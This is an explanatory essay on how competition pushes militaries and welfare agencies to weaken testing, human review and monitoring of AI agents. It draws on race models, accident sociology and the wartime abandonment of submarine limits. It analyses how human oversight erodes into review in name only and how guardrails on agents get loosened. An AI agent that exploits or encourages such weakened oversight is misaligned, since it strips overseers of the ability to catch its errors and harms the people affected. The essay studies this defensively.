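# How competitive pressure erodes safeguards as militaries and governments adopt AI agents

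## Safeguards, human review and AI agents in government

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, such as running software, sending messages or directing sensors. Armed forces and civilian agencies have begun to give agents work that staff officers, analysts and clerks used to do. Most of these organizations require someone to test and approve a system first, and often a person must also review its output before anything happens. These steps slow the handover, so officials who believe a rival is moving faster have a reason to weaken or skip them, and some have done so. Before AI, navies faced a version of this problem with submarines, and nuclear commands faced one with the locks on their warheads.

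### Agents, decision support and weapons

Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) defines agentic AI as software that can execute complex tasks on its own, such as customer service, scheduling and writing code. A military task works in much the same way. In an invented example, an officer has to stop supply trucks from crossing a bridge before dawn and types that goal into the agent. The agent then queries intelligence databases, orders a new satellite pass, compares aircraft and munitions, checks the bridge against a list of protected sites, simulates several versions of the raid and writes a draft order. The officer signs the draft or sends it back.

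The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has been buying software that comes close to this. In March 2025 it announced Thunderforge, a planning system from Scale AI and its partners. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the military wanted it to draft operations plans and orders, wargame the alternatives automatically and compare their advantages. Breaking Defense (2025) described the drafts as documents for staff officers to review. A newer system, Agent Network, uses agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and gives commanders options within seconds. The Department of War states that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persisted.

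A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or drafts choices, such as lists of targets, for a person to approve. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System. Its image-recognition models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the user can then select a target, see which nearby forces could strike it and compare them on measures such as time to strike. Similar software could serve more routine purposes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined two of them, resupplying Army units with ammunition and planning daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline.

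An agent takes the steps between question and answer that a person takes with ordinary decision support. A Maven user makes a choice at each screen, while the officer in the bridge example makes one at the start and one at the end. In between, the agent decides which reports to open, which aircraft to leave out and how to read the list of protected sites. Some of these steps are actions in their own right, such as the satellite pass, which happened before anyone approved anything. The distinction is not sharp, because a decision-support system can contain agents, as Agent Network does. A commander who makes the final selection may then be choosing among options that agents have already narrowed.

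The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons addresses systems that can select targets and apply force without a person approving each shot. Such weapons have existed for about half a century. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on them, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defense systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions as examples. The group points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. Modern AI models learn their rules from data, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those they trained on. This is also true of AI agents that do planning and don't fire weapons.

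In a civilian example, also invented, a welfare office gives an agent a claim for disability benefit. The agent reads the form, requests payroll records from the tax authority, writes to the claimant for a missing medical letter, applies the eligibility rules and drafts a decision. If the office allows it, the agent also issues the payment or the refusal. A single error does less damage than a bad strike, but the agent may repeat it across thousands of claims before anyone appeals.

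METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how much work an agent can do between human checks with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

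The 27-hour figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also refers to tasks on which an agent is expected to succeed only half the time. When METR looked at an older model on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so running an agent again will not fix every failure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier work. The figure is therefore fairly directly relevant to a military cyber team, but it probably overstates what an agent could do with a strike plan or a disputed benefit claim.

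Even a much smaller figure would be a problem for the reviewer. Checking three days of expert work line by line uses up much of the time the agent saved, and a reviewer who only skims the work is trusting the agent.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any rule, test, approval, technical lock or independent check meant to keep people from using a system wrongly or before it is ready. Organizations combine several safeguards, which apply to a new system in roughly the following order.

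1. Testing before use. Engineers run the system on realistic cases and record where it fails. An independent tester, meaning an office that evaluates a system and does not answer to the people who build or field it, has the least reason to pass a weak one. The test conditions matter as much as the tester: Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model that learned from overhead images of Houston and would do poorly over Russia or Germany.
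2. Approval to field. A named official reads the test results and accepts responsibility for putting the system into service.
3. Limits on use. The organization restricts where the system may operate, what data it may open and which actions it may take. The welfare office might let its agent approve claims but never refuse them.
4. Human review of each action. Human review is a requirement that a person examine a machine's output or proposed action and be able to reject it. Both halves count. Someone who sees the output and has no power to stop it is a spectator.
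5. Monitoring afterwards. Staff keep logs, count errors and pull the system back when the errors rise.
6. Outside audit. People from beyond the organization, such as a legislature's auditors, check whether the other layers exist anywhere except on paper.

Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks, has most of these safeguards in place for its own agents. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the command set up a task force in April 2026, which has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. The task force trains the agents and runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. It gives them narrow permissions because it treats a new agent like a new human operator. People check each piece of work and retrain the agent before moving on, and the task force lets agents work inside the Army's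 live network only over time. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. This is the commander's own assessment, and outside audit is the only one of the safeguards that the article does not describe.

The layers depend on one another. If a commander skips the tests, the reviewer becomes the only person who can catch an unknown flaw before it has an effect, and usually isn't told so. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues for oversight at every stage, from purchase and training through deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a legislature that waits until a system is in service will find the early layers hard to restore, because by then the program has supporters and units depend on the system.

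### In the loop and on the loop

Human review takes two forms. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. In a welfare office, for example, a clerk signs every refusal before it goes out. The system can act without approval when a human is on the loop, but a person can stop it, as when a supervisor watches refusals go out and can halt the batch.

When the person is absent or overloaded, work with a human in the loop piles up and somebody complains about the delay, whereas work with a human on the loop continues and nobody notices. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that oversight on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions", because machines act faster than people think and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. This is a strong claim from a group with a bill to promote,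 and it needs to be tested by experiment. But automation bias would also affect a human in the loop, who can press "approve" mechanically.

The group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Field commanders could waive it, and defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a radar track is an airliner, but it is clearly too short to review a plan. The Army's experimental planner COA-GPT, which took part in an exercise at Fort Irwin in July, is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. If it succeeds, the officer's review of the plan will become the slowest step in the process and the obvious one to shorten.

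### How safeguards erode

Erosion is the weakening of a safeguard, and it takes five forms. The examples are invented.

- Repeal: the organization abolishes the rule. A defense ministry deletes its requirement that an outside laboratory test targeting agents.
- Waiver: an official gives permission to skip a requirement that otherwise still stands. A general lets one brigade use a planning agent six months before its tests are due to finish.
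- Loss of staff: the people who carry out the rule leave, and nobody replaces them. A testing office goes from forty engineers to nine and has as many systems to test as before.
- Narrowed scope: the rule covers fewer cases than it did. A benefits agency that used to review every refusal now reviews only those worth more than $10,000.
- Review in name only: a person still signs but has stopped checking. A clerk approves 2,000 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour shift, about fourteen seconds each, and rejects none.

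Repeal of a safeguard is the easiest to see, because the text of the rule changes. A waiver leaves a document, though often not a public one. Cutting staff or approving decisions without real review leaves the written rule unchanged, so someone who read only the regulations would conclude that nothing had happened.

Weakening a safeguard can be reasonable. Eubank said that the Army's cyber command wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as its agents learn, and a good record is a sensible reason to give an agent more freedom. But Army officials also say that adversaries are using the technology against the United States and that it is too powerful not to use, which also favors loosening the limits. To tell whether the command is acting on its agents' record or on competitive pressure, an observer would need to know what record it requires before it loosens a limit, and whether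 it has ever tightened one again.

### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the belief that an organization will lose ground to a rival if it is cautious. This belief can be right or wrong. Writers for Harvard's Belfer Center argue that planning agents could reduce groupthink and favor-chasing and give decision makers new approaches. If they are right, an armed force that holds these agents back loses those benefits as well as speed. There are three kinds of rival, and each puts pressure on safeguards in a different way.

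In war, everyone can see the harm an enemy can do when review is slow. A target escapes while a lawyer reads the file, or a unit takes fire while it waits for permission. The enemy can also prevent human review by jamming the link between a drone and its operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards such jamming as the strongest military argument for letting machines act alone, and also as the situation in which an error is hardest to stop. Commanders can at least learn within days whether a faster procedure hit the right targets, if they check.

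In peacetime, officials have to estimate how far a foreign power has got with AI and which safeguards it is willing to skip, with no battle to settle the matter. Annett and Giordano (2026), who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describe the result in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They argue that the drive to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate. Their argument is about incentives and has no cases or measurements behind it, but the damage they describe would not show up in a list of repealed rules.

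Agencies and suppliers also compete for budgets and contracts. When the Army asked industry for agents to defend its networks, it received more than 100 submissions, and Lawrence reported that it narrowed them to ten companies and then to two. A company in that position has little reason to volunteer for slower tests but good reason to talk about the enemy, as Scale AI does when it promises forces that "outpace and outmaneuver even our most capable opponents". When companies sell to the military this way, commercial rivalry is hard to separate from military rivalry.

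Unlike a military, a welfare office has no enemy, though it may have suppliers trying to sell to it and a neighboring agency that processes claims faster. It may also have a backlog and a small budget. Offices often drop checks to save money even when they have no rival, so a lapsed safeguard is not by itself evidence of competitive pressure. Blaming competition requires evidence that the office would have kept the safeguard without a rival.

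### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare safeguards that seem as different as a submarine treaty, a lock on a nuclear warhead and a clerk's signature.

1. Who owned the safeguard? The owner is whoever could change it or enforce it: the unit that used the weapon, a separate office, a legislature, a foreign government.
2. Could the users waive it? A rule that the people under pressure can set aside depends on their restraint at the moment when they have least of it. The five-second window, with its waiver for commanders, would be a rule of this sort.
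3. Did it cost speed? Some safeguards delay every action, as a second signature does. Others take their time beforehand and add almost nothing at the moment of use.
4. If it lapsed, what restored it? The cause might be an accident, a scandal, a court, the end of a war or a discovery that the shortcut did not work. In some cases nothing did.

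## Theories of why rivals cut safeguards

Theorists offer two explanations for why competitive pressure loosens safeguards. Economists and political scientists treat it as a choice in which leaders weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of losing to a rival, and give up some safety when losing looks worse. Sociologists who study accidents describe something closer to a habit, in which safeguards weaken without anyone deciding to be less safe. A general who chose to cut testing should restore it on learning that the enemy is far behind, but one who let it lapse out of habit may not have noticed the lapse.

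### A race between two rivals

Much of the later work on AI races builds on a short technical report from Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability is how good the team is at building the system. The team cannot change it during the race.
- The safety level, from 0 to 1, is how many precautions the team takes. It is also the probability that the team's system works as intended if that team wins, so a safety level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.
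- Enmity, also from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds losing to another. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus the enmity between the teams if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster.

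Suppose two rivals know each other's capability. The lead is the gap between their capabilities. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard has two options.

1. It can stay behind. The leader's system then works with probability s, which gives the laggard an expected payoff of s × (1 − enmity).
2. It can cut corners to overtake. To do this it has to drop its own safety level to just under s − lead. It then wins, and its system works with roughly that probability, so its expected payoff is about s − lead.

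If s is the leader's safety level, the laggard skimps on safety when s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s being greater than lead ÷ enmity. The highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the laggard to do this is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The leader takes every precaution if the enmity is 0.3 or less. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.8 when the enmity was 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would give the laggard a payoff of about 0.5, while staying behind would give it only 0.4. The laggard loses the race in all of these equilibria, but its ability to overtake lowers the leader's safety level.

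The model predicts that safeguards shrink when a rival gets closer or when losing to it seems worse. It is less clear how well this applies to military AI agents, because the model has one finish line and one winner, whereas armed forces field many systems over many years. Facing a rival with a slightly better planning agent is more like facing one with a slightly better tank than one with the first atomic bomb, so enmity in the model's sense should be low and safeguards should mostly survive. But an official who believes that AI will decide the next war will act as though enmity were high.

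### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range evenly from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
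| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The model's inputs are invented, so only the pattern of its results is of interest. More information usually makes a two-team race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams that are closely matched will both take risks. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. More competitors also usually raise the danger, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team then rarely wins.

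This finding depends on the higher score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. By the paper's formula, a side that is 0.3 ahead in performance wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 10. When luck plays no part, the leader's safety level is again its lead divided by the enmity.

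Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety produces a large gain in the chance of winning. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. In the main simulation, it is riskier only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge reduces risk, mainly because laggards learn that they are too far behind for cutting corners to be worthwhile. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, as it could if two armies both field agents, because neither side then gets the full benefit of its own caution. A state that fears disasters takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful.

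Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without showing the missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that a credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the race was close, and the United States sped up. The cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a model in which openness can either calm or provoke a rival will fit many histories.

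Secrecy looks worse when rivals could agree to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Two firms in that model race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Armstrong and colleagues had noted in a footnote that keeping teams ignorant of each other may reduce the danger in a single race, but also makes it harder for them to build trust.

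### Safer technology and large leads

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, field the most powerful version it can build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states, and the model assumes that it is worse for each than losing the race.

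In one example of a race between two states, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster at each use, both states field it at every stage of the race. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can find it too risky and hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait too. If engineers reduce the risk from just above 17% to just below it, each use becomes slightly safer, but the laggard starts using the technology and the overall chance of disaster jumps. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements then reduce the danger. When enmity is high, improvements are more likely to help from the start, because the rivals would have fielded the risky version anyway.

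Army Cyber Command's plan to reduce the guardrails on its agents as they learn has the same structure. If the agents make errors half as often but the command gives them three times as much unchecked work, total errors rise. That may be acceptable if the extra work is valuable enough, but the command should then track total errors as well as the error rate.

A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that it does, but Stafford and colleagues find that the effect depends on the laggard. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it a realistic chance of winning, the laggard waits, and a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology could still win, the laggard gambles, and the leader may then take more risk to finish first. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner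 who has fallen behind but could still win by cutting across the track. Such a race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because both sides can then compete with versions of the technology they understand.

The models described so far concern disasters that strike both rivals, while a faulty planning agent mostly harms the army that uses it and the people it targets. Stafford and colleagues also modeled a disaster that harms only the state that causes it, and both of their main results held. In this version, a state no longer has a reason to act first to prevent its rival's disaster, but it still gives up safety to win.

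### When caution is in a state's own interest

Some models describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out accidents, so a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues is always less secure than if it had kept going.

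Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the accident back in. Their model concerns a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the cost of that catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. Four situations follow:

- If the cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
- If it is low, both race, especially when they are close to level.
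- In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.
- In a lopsided race, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going.

Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the 15% is their own reading of expert surveys. The general point doesn't depend on that figure. Whether caution is the better choice depends on how bad the people in charge think an accident would be compared with losing.

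If governments keep safeguards because they fear the consequences of removing them, officials would give up the checks on everyday systems first. A government might keep people in charge of nuclear launch because it can imagine the alternative, but a flawed supply plan or a wrongly refused benefit is far less frightening.

### How militaries change

Armies are harder to steer than the states in the race models, which are single actors that can set their safety level at will. The political scientist Horowitz, in *The diffusion of military power*, asks why some armed forces take up an innovation quickly while others counter it, look for allies or stay neutral. In his adoption-capacity theory, the choice depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organization has to change to use it. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes him as saying that these two requirements also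 shape the innovation's effect on international politics.

The theory is about adoption, and applying it to safeguards is an inference. Additional copies of an AI agent are cheap compared with aircraft carriers, so many armed forces will find reorganizing harder than paying for the agents. They have to retrain staff, connect old databases and decide who answers for an agent's mistakes. They also have to change their testing offices and review procedures. A military that is keen to adopt agents but slow to reorganize could be tempted to put them into service first and build the checks later. A military that cannot reorganize at all may keep its old safeguards for years through inertia, which an outside observer could easily mistake for prudence.

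The theory also suggests that a military doesn't have to copy an enemy's new technology. An army worried about enemy drones can buy jammers instead of removing the human approval step from its own drones. The race models leave out this option because every competitor in them is pursuing the same technology.

### Accidents without a decision

Sociologists of accidents try to explain why competent people who have safety rules to follow still have disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the main answers and applies them to AI companies.

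Charles Perrow's theory is the most pessimistic, because he regards catastrophic accidents as inevitable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave the operators contradictory readings. Their training had not covered that combination of faults, so they made important decisions based on a mistaken picture of the reactor.

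In Perrow's view, a safeguard can fail even when there is no rival and nobody has weakened it. Several AI agents that pass results to one another within seconds would be complex and tightly coupled, and a person monitoring only the final output could do little to stop a failure. Pauses between steps and barriers between systems would help more, but they are also the safeguards that slow operations the most, which makes them obvious ones to cut when a rival appears.

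According to Barkett and colleagues, Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with nuclear weapons, showed how political pressure and bureaucratic interests shape what an organization's units do and make Perrow's problem worse. Whether a safeguard survives therefore depends on whose interests it serves. Unlike an independent tester, a unit that earns praise for speed and runs its own safety checks has a reason to report that the checks went well.

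Diane Vaughan's theory comes from a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In what she calls the normalization of deviance, people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the practice as normal. The managers in her account sincerely believe they are being safe. Vaughan contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule after judging that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The race models assume something close to an amoral calculator.

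Suppose a general grants a waiver that lets one brigade use a planning agent before its tests are finished, and the brigade has no accidents. A second brigade cites the first when it asks for the same permission. By the fifth request, the staff have a form for it. The testing rule is still in force and the agent is no safer than it was at the start, but an officer who wants to wait for the tests now has to explain why.

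Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait.
- People take a run without accidents as evidence of safety.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- The overseers grow close to those they oversee.

Competition contributes directly to the first of these. Sidney Dekker, another theorist in this tradition, says that organizations under sustained competitive pressure move toward the limits of safe operation in small steps, and that each step makes the next easier to justify.

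The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a rival can start such a process. When Airbus announced a more efficient competitor, the A320neo, Boeing modified its old 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Over time, engineers gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment. The safeguard was certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the work, and agency managers overruled their own engineers. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, before a congressional investigation exposed this arrangement.

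Barkett and colleagues picked their cases because investigators had documented the disasters thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of the same dynamics in every sector. If drift is that common, most drifting organizations never have a catastrophe, and we can't tell from the theory alone which ones will.

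### Whether there is a race, and whether cutting corners wins it

Defense analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "There is no AI arms race." Scharre notes in the article, which is on the website of his think tank, CNAS, that senior Pentagon official Michael Griffin said in 2018 that the United States was not yet in such a race. Griffin was calling for more investment at the time, so people can also use the absence of a race to argue for speed.

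Part of the dispute is over the definition of an arms race. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to stockpile an existing weapon from races to master a new technology, and their model covers only the second kind. A country could be in a technology race without the stockpiling that people associate with an arms race. More importantly for safeguards, Scharre himself warns that the perception of a race may lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Competitors who wrongly believe a rival is ahead can skip the same tests as those who are right.

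US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That finding doesn't settle how fast the Chinese military is fielding ordinary AI agents. In a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The survey measures opinion, and none of this evidence shows that any particular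 safeguard has been dropped.

Another objection is that the race is real but dropping safeguards does not help to win it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines three promises behind the case for deregulating AI.

Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed does not give a country a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so the country gains only a few months. This argument is strong for AI models but weaker for armed forces, because a rival can copy software quickly but, if Horowitz is right, cannot copy an organization that knows how to use it. In a war, a few months' advantage may also be all a commander wants.

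The second promise is that cutting rules will speed up innovation. Abiri replies that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. This reply fits some safeguards better than others. Early testing can save an army from buying a system that doesn't work, but requiring a person to approve each strike will always take some time. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect war to push armies toward less safe AI only if safety greatly reduces performance and that loss outweighs the value soldiers place on reliable and predictable equipment.

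The third promise is greater national security. Abiri argues that deregulation undermines it, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then by widening access to biological weapons, and eventually by leading to AI that nobody can control. These harms come mostly from unregulated civilian AI and are less directly relevant to whether an army should test its own agents.

In the race models, cutting safety is sensible for each side but bad for both together. Abiri thinks it often fails even the side that does it, and that the case for cutting safety survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, officials who drop a safeguard because of a rival may be making a mistake. Better information could correct that mistake, but it would have to overcome the interests Abiri describes, and Sagan's work gives little reason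 for optimism about that.

### Predictions that separate the theories

If a rival falls behind, or turns out never to have been close, Armstrong's model predicts that safety will go back up because the lead has grown. Vaughan's theory gives no reason to expect this, since people have come to see the looser practice as normal. Emery-Xu and colleagues report two facts that are hard to reconcile with the race models. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead in missiles, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. Neither fact is decisive, because a missile count doesn't measure safety, and the United States was also at war with Japan during the Manhattan Project. A better test is what happened to safeguards after wars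 ended.

The theories also predict different things about which safeguards go first. If leaders are calculating, they will drop the safeguards that slow them down most and keep the quick ones, so a lock that adds two seconds should outlast a six-month test. If Sagan is right, who controls a safeguard should matter more than how much delay it causes. A slow safeguard can survive if it belongs to an office with its own reasons for caution, and a quick one can disappear if the unit under pressure controls it. Independent control should make less difference in the race models, because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

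Risk compensation and normalization also differ in what an organization accepts as grounds for loosening safeguards. Risk compensation begins with a real improvement, so the organization's records should show better test results before it removes limits. Normalization requires only a period without an accident. If an agency widens an AI agent's permissions after a year without accidents in which nobody measured the agent's error rate, that is evidence for Vaughan's theory of normalization.

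When human review fails, written records offer the clearest way to tell these theories apart. Officials who decide that review puts them at too great a disadvantage will change or waive the rule, probably citing the rival. Drift leaves review in place in name only, with faster approvals and fewer rejections, and can happen without a rival. Perrow's theory predicts that even a careful reviewer with full authority will sometimes approve a disaster, because the screen did not show the harmful combination of steps.

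## Wartime limits on submarines, bombing and poison gas

In the two world wars, the same governments had to decide whether to keep limits on submarines, bombing and poison gas while fighting largely the same enemies. Navies abandoned the limits on submarines in both wars. Britain gave up its limits on bombing in stages between 1940 and 1942. Gas use spread through the armies of the First World War, but there was little of it on Europe's battlefields in the Second. The pressure to win was intense throughout, so it can't alone explain why the limit on gas held there in the Second World War when the others didn't.

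### Submarines and the duty to warn

Before 1914, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship was supposed to stop it, search it and get the people on board to safety before sinking it. This suited surface cruisers, but a submarine lost its main protection, concealment, as soon as it surfaced to give a warning. A 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article described how a submarine would have to follow this procedure. It would have to approach unseen, because a merchant ship that spotted it on the horizon could probably escape. It would then have a few minutes to order the ship to stop. If the ship obeyed, the submarine would have nowhere to put the passengers and so could not legally sink it.

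Germany first set the rule aside in February 1915, but backed down when the United States protested over the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* and, in 1916, over an attack on the ferry *Sussex*. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that unrestricted attacks could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg feared that the attacks would bring the United States into the war, but gave way in January 1917. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war in April. The submarines exceeded Holtzendorff's monthly target that spring, but Britain organized convoys and fought on. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, the laggard gambles because it expects to lose a cautious race, and Germany behaved in much the same way.

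After the war, governments wrote the rule down again. A 1922 treaty, whose text is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed submarines no exemption under any circumstances, but it never took effect. Article 22 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty did, and it had no expiry date. The 1936 London Protocol repeated it word for word, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. In lagen.nu's text, a ship's lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another vessel is near enough to make them safe in the prevailing weather. Britain, the United States and Japan signed the protocol on 6 November 1936, and Germany joined 17 days later, according to the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

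The US Navy was already thinking about how to defeat Japan, which depended on imports. Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, recounts how Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare in March 1941 and the General Board, the Navy's senior advisory panel, rejected the idea. The chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, kept the report. Stark knew that the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the matter there, but he wrote to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet to tell him what to expect. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Stark sent the order quoted in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare." Wisecup found no document showing that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

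Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, the book that Wisecup and HistoryNet were reviewing, shows that the order was not revenge, despite its timing. A Japanese submarine had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship within minutes of the attack, but officials in Washington probably did not know this, and the Navy had already planned its own campaign. The strategic case for the order was strong. Prewar doctrine forbade submarines even to try to stop and search merchant ships sailing alone, and Japan had no systematic convoys until March 1944, so most Japanese merchant ships would have been off limits. Holwitt thinks the United States would have dropped the rule sooner or later, but is troubled that naval officers made the decision with almost no civilian involvement.

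The order in effect waived the Navy's written instructions, which still bound submarines to Article 22 when they were reissued in April 1944. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorizing it to fight in a way those instructions prohibited. Nobody wrote a new limit to replace the old one. After sinking three fishing boats, the submarine captain Slade Cutter could not stomach sinking more and asked Admiral Charles Lockwood for guidance. Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. Another captain, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on the survivors of a transport in January 1943. He took them for Japanese troops, but many were Indian prisoners of war. Morton's superiors never censured him. Holwitt regards the shooting as a direct consequence of unrestricted warfare, because the Navy had left each captain to decide its limits.

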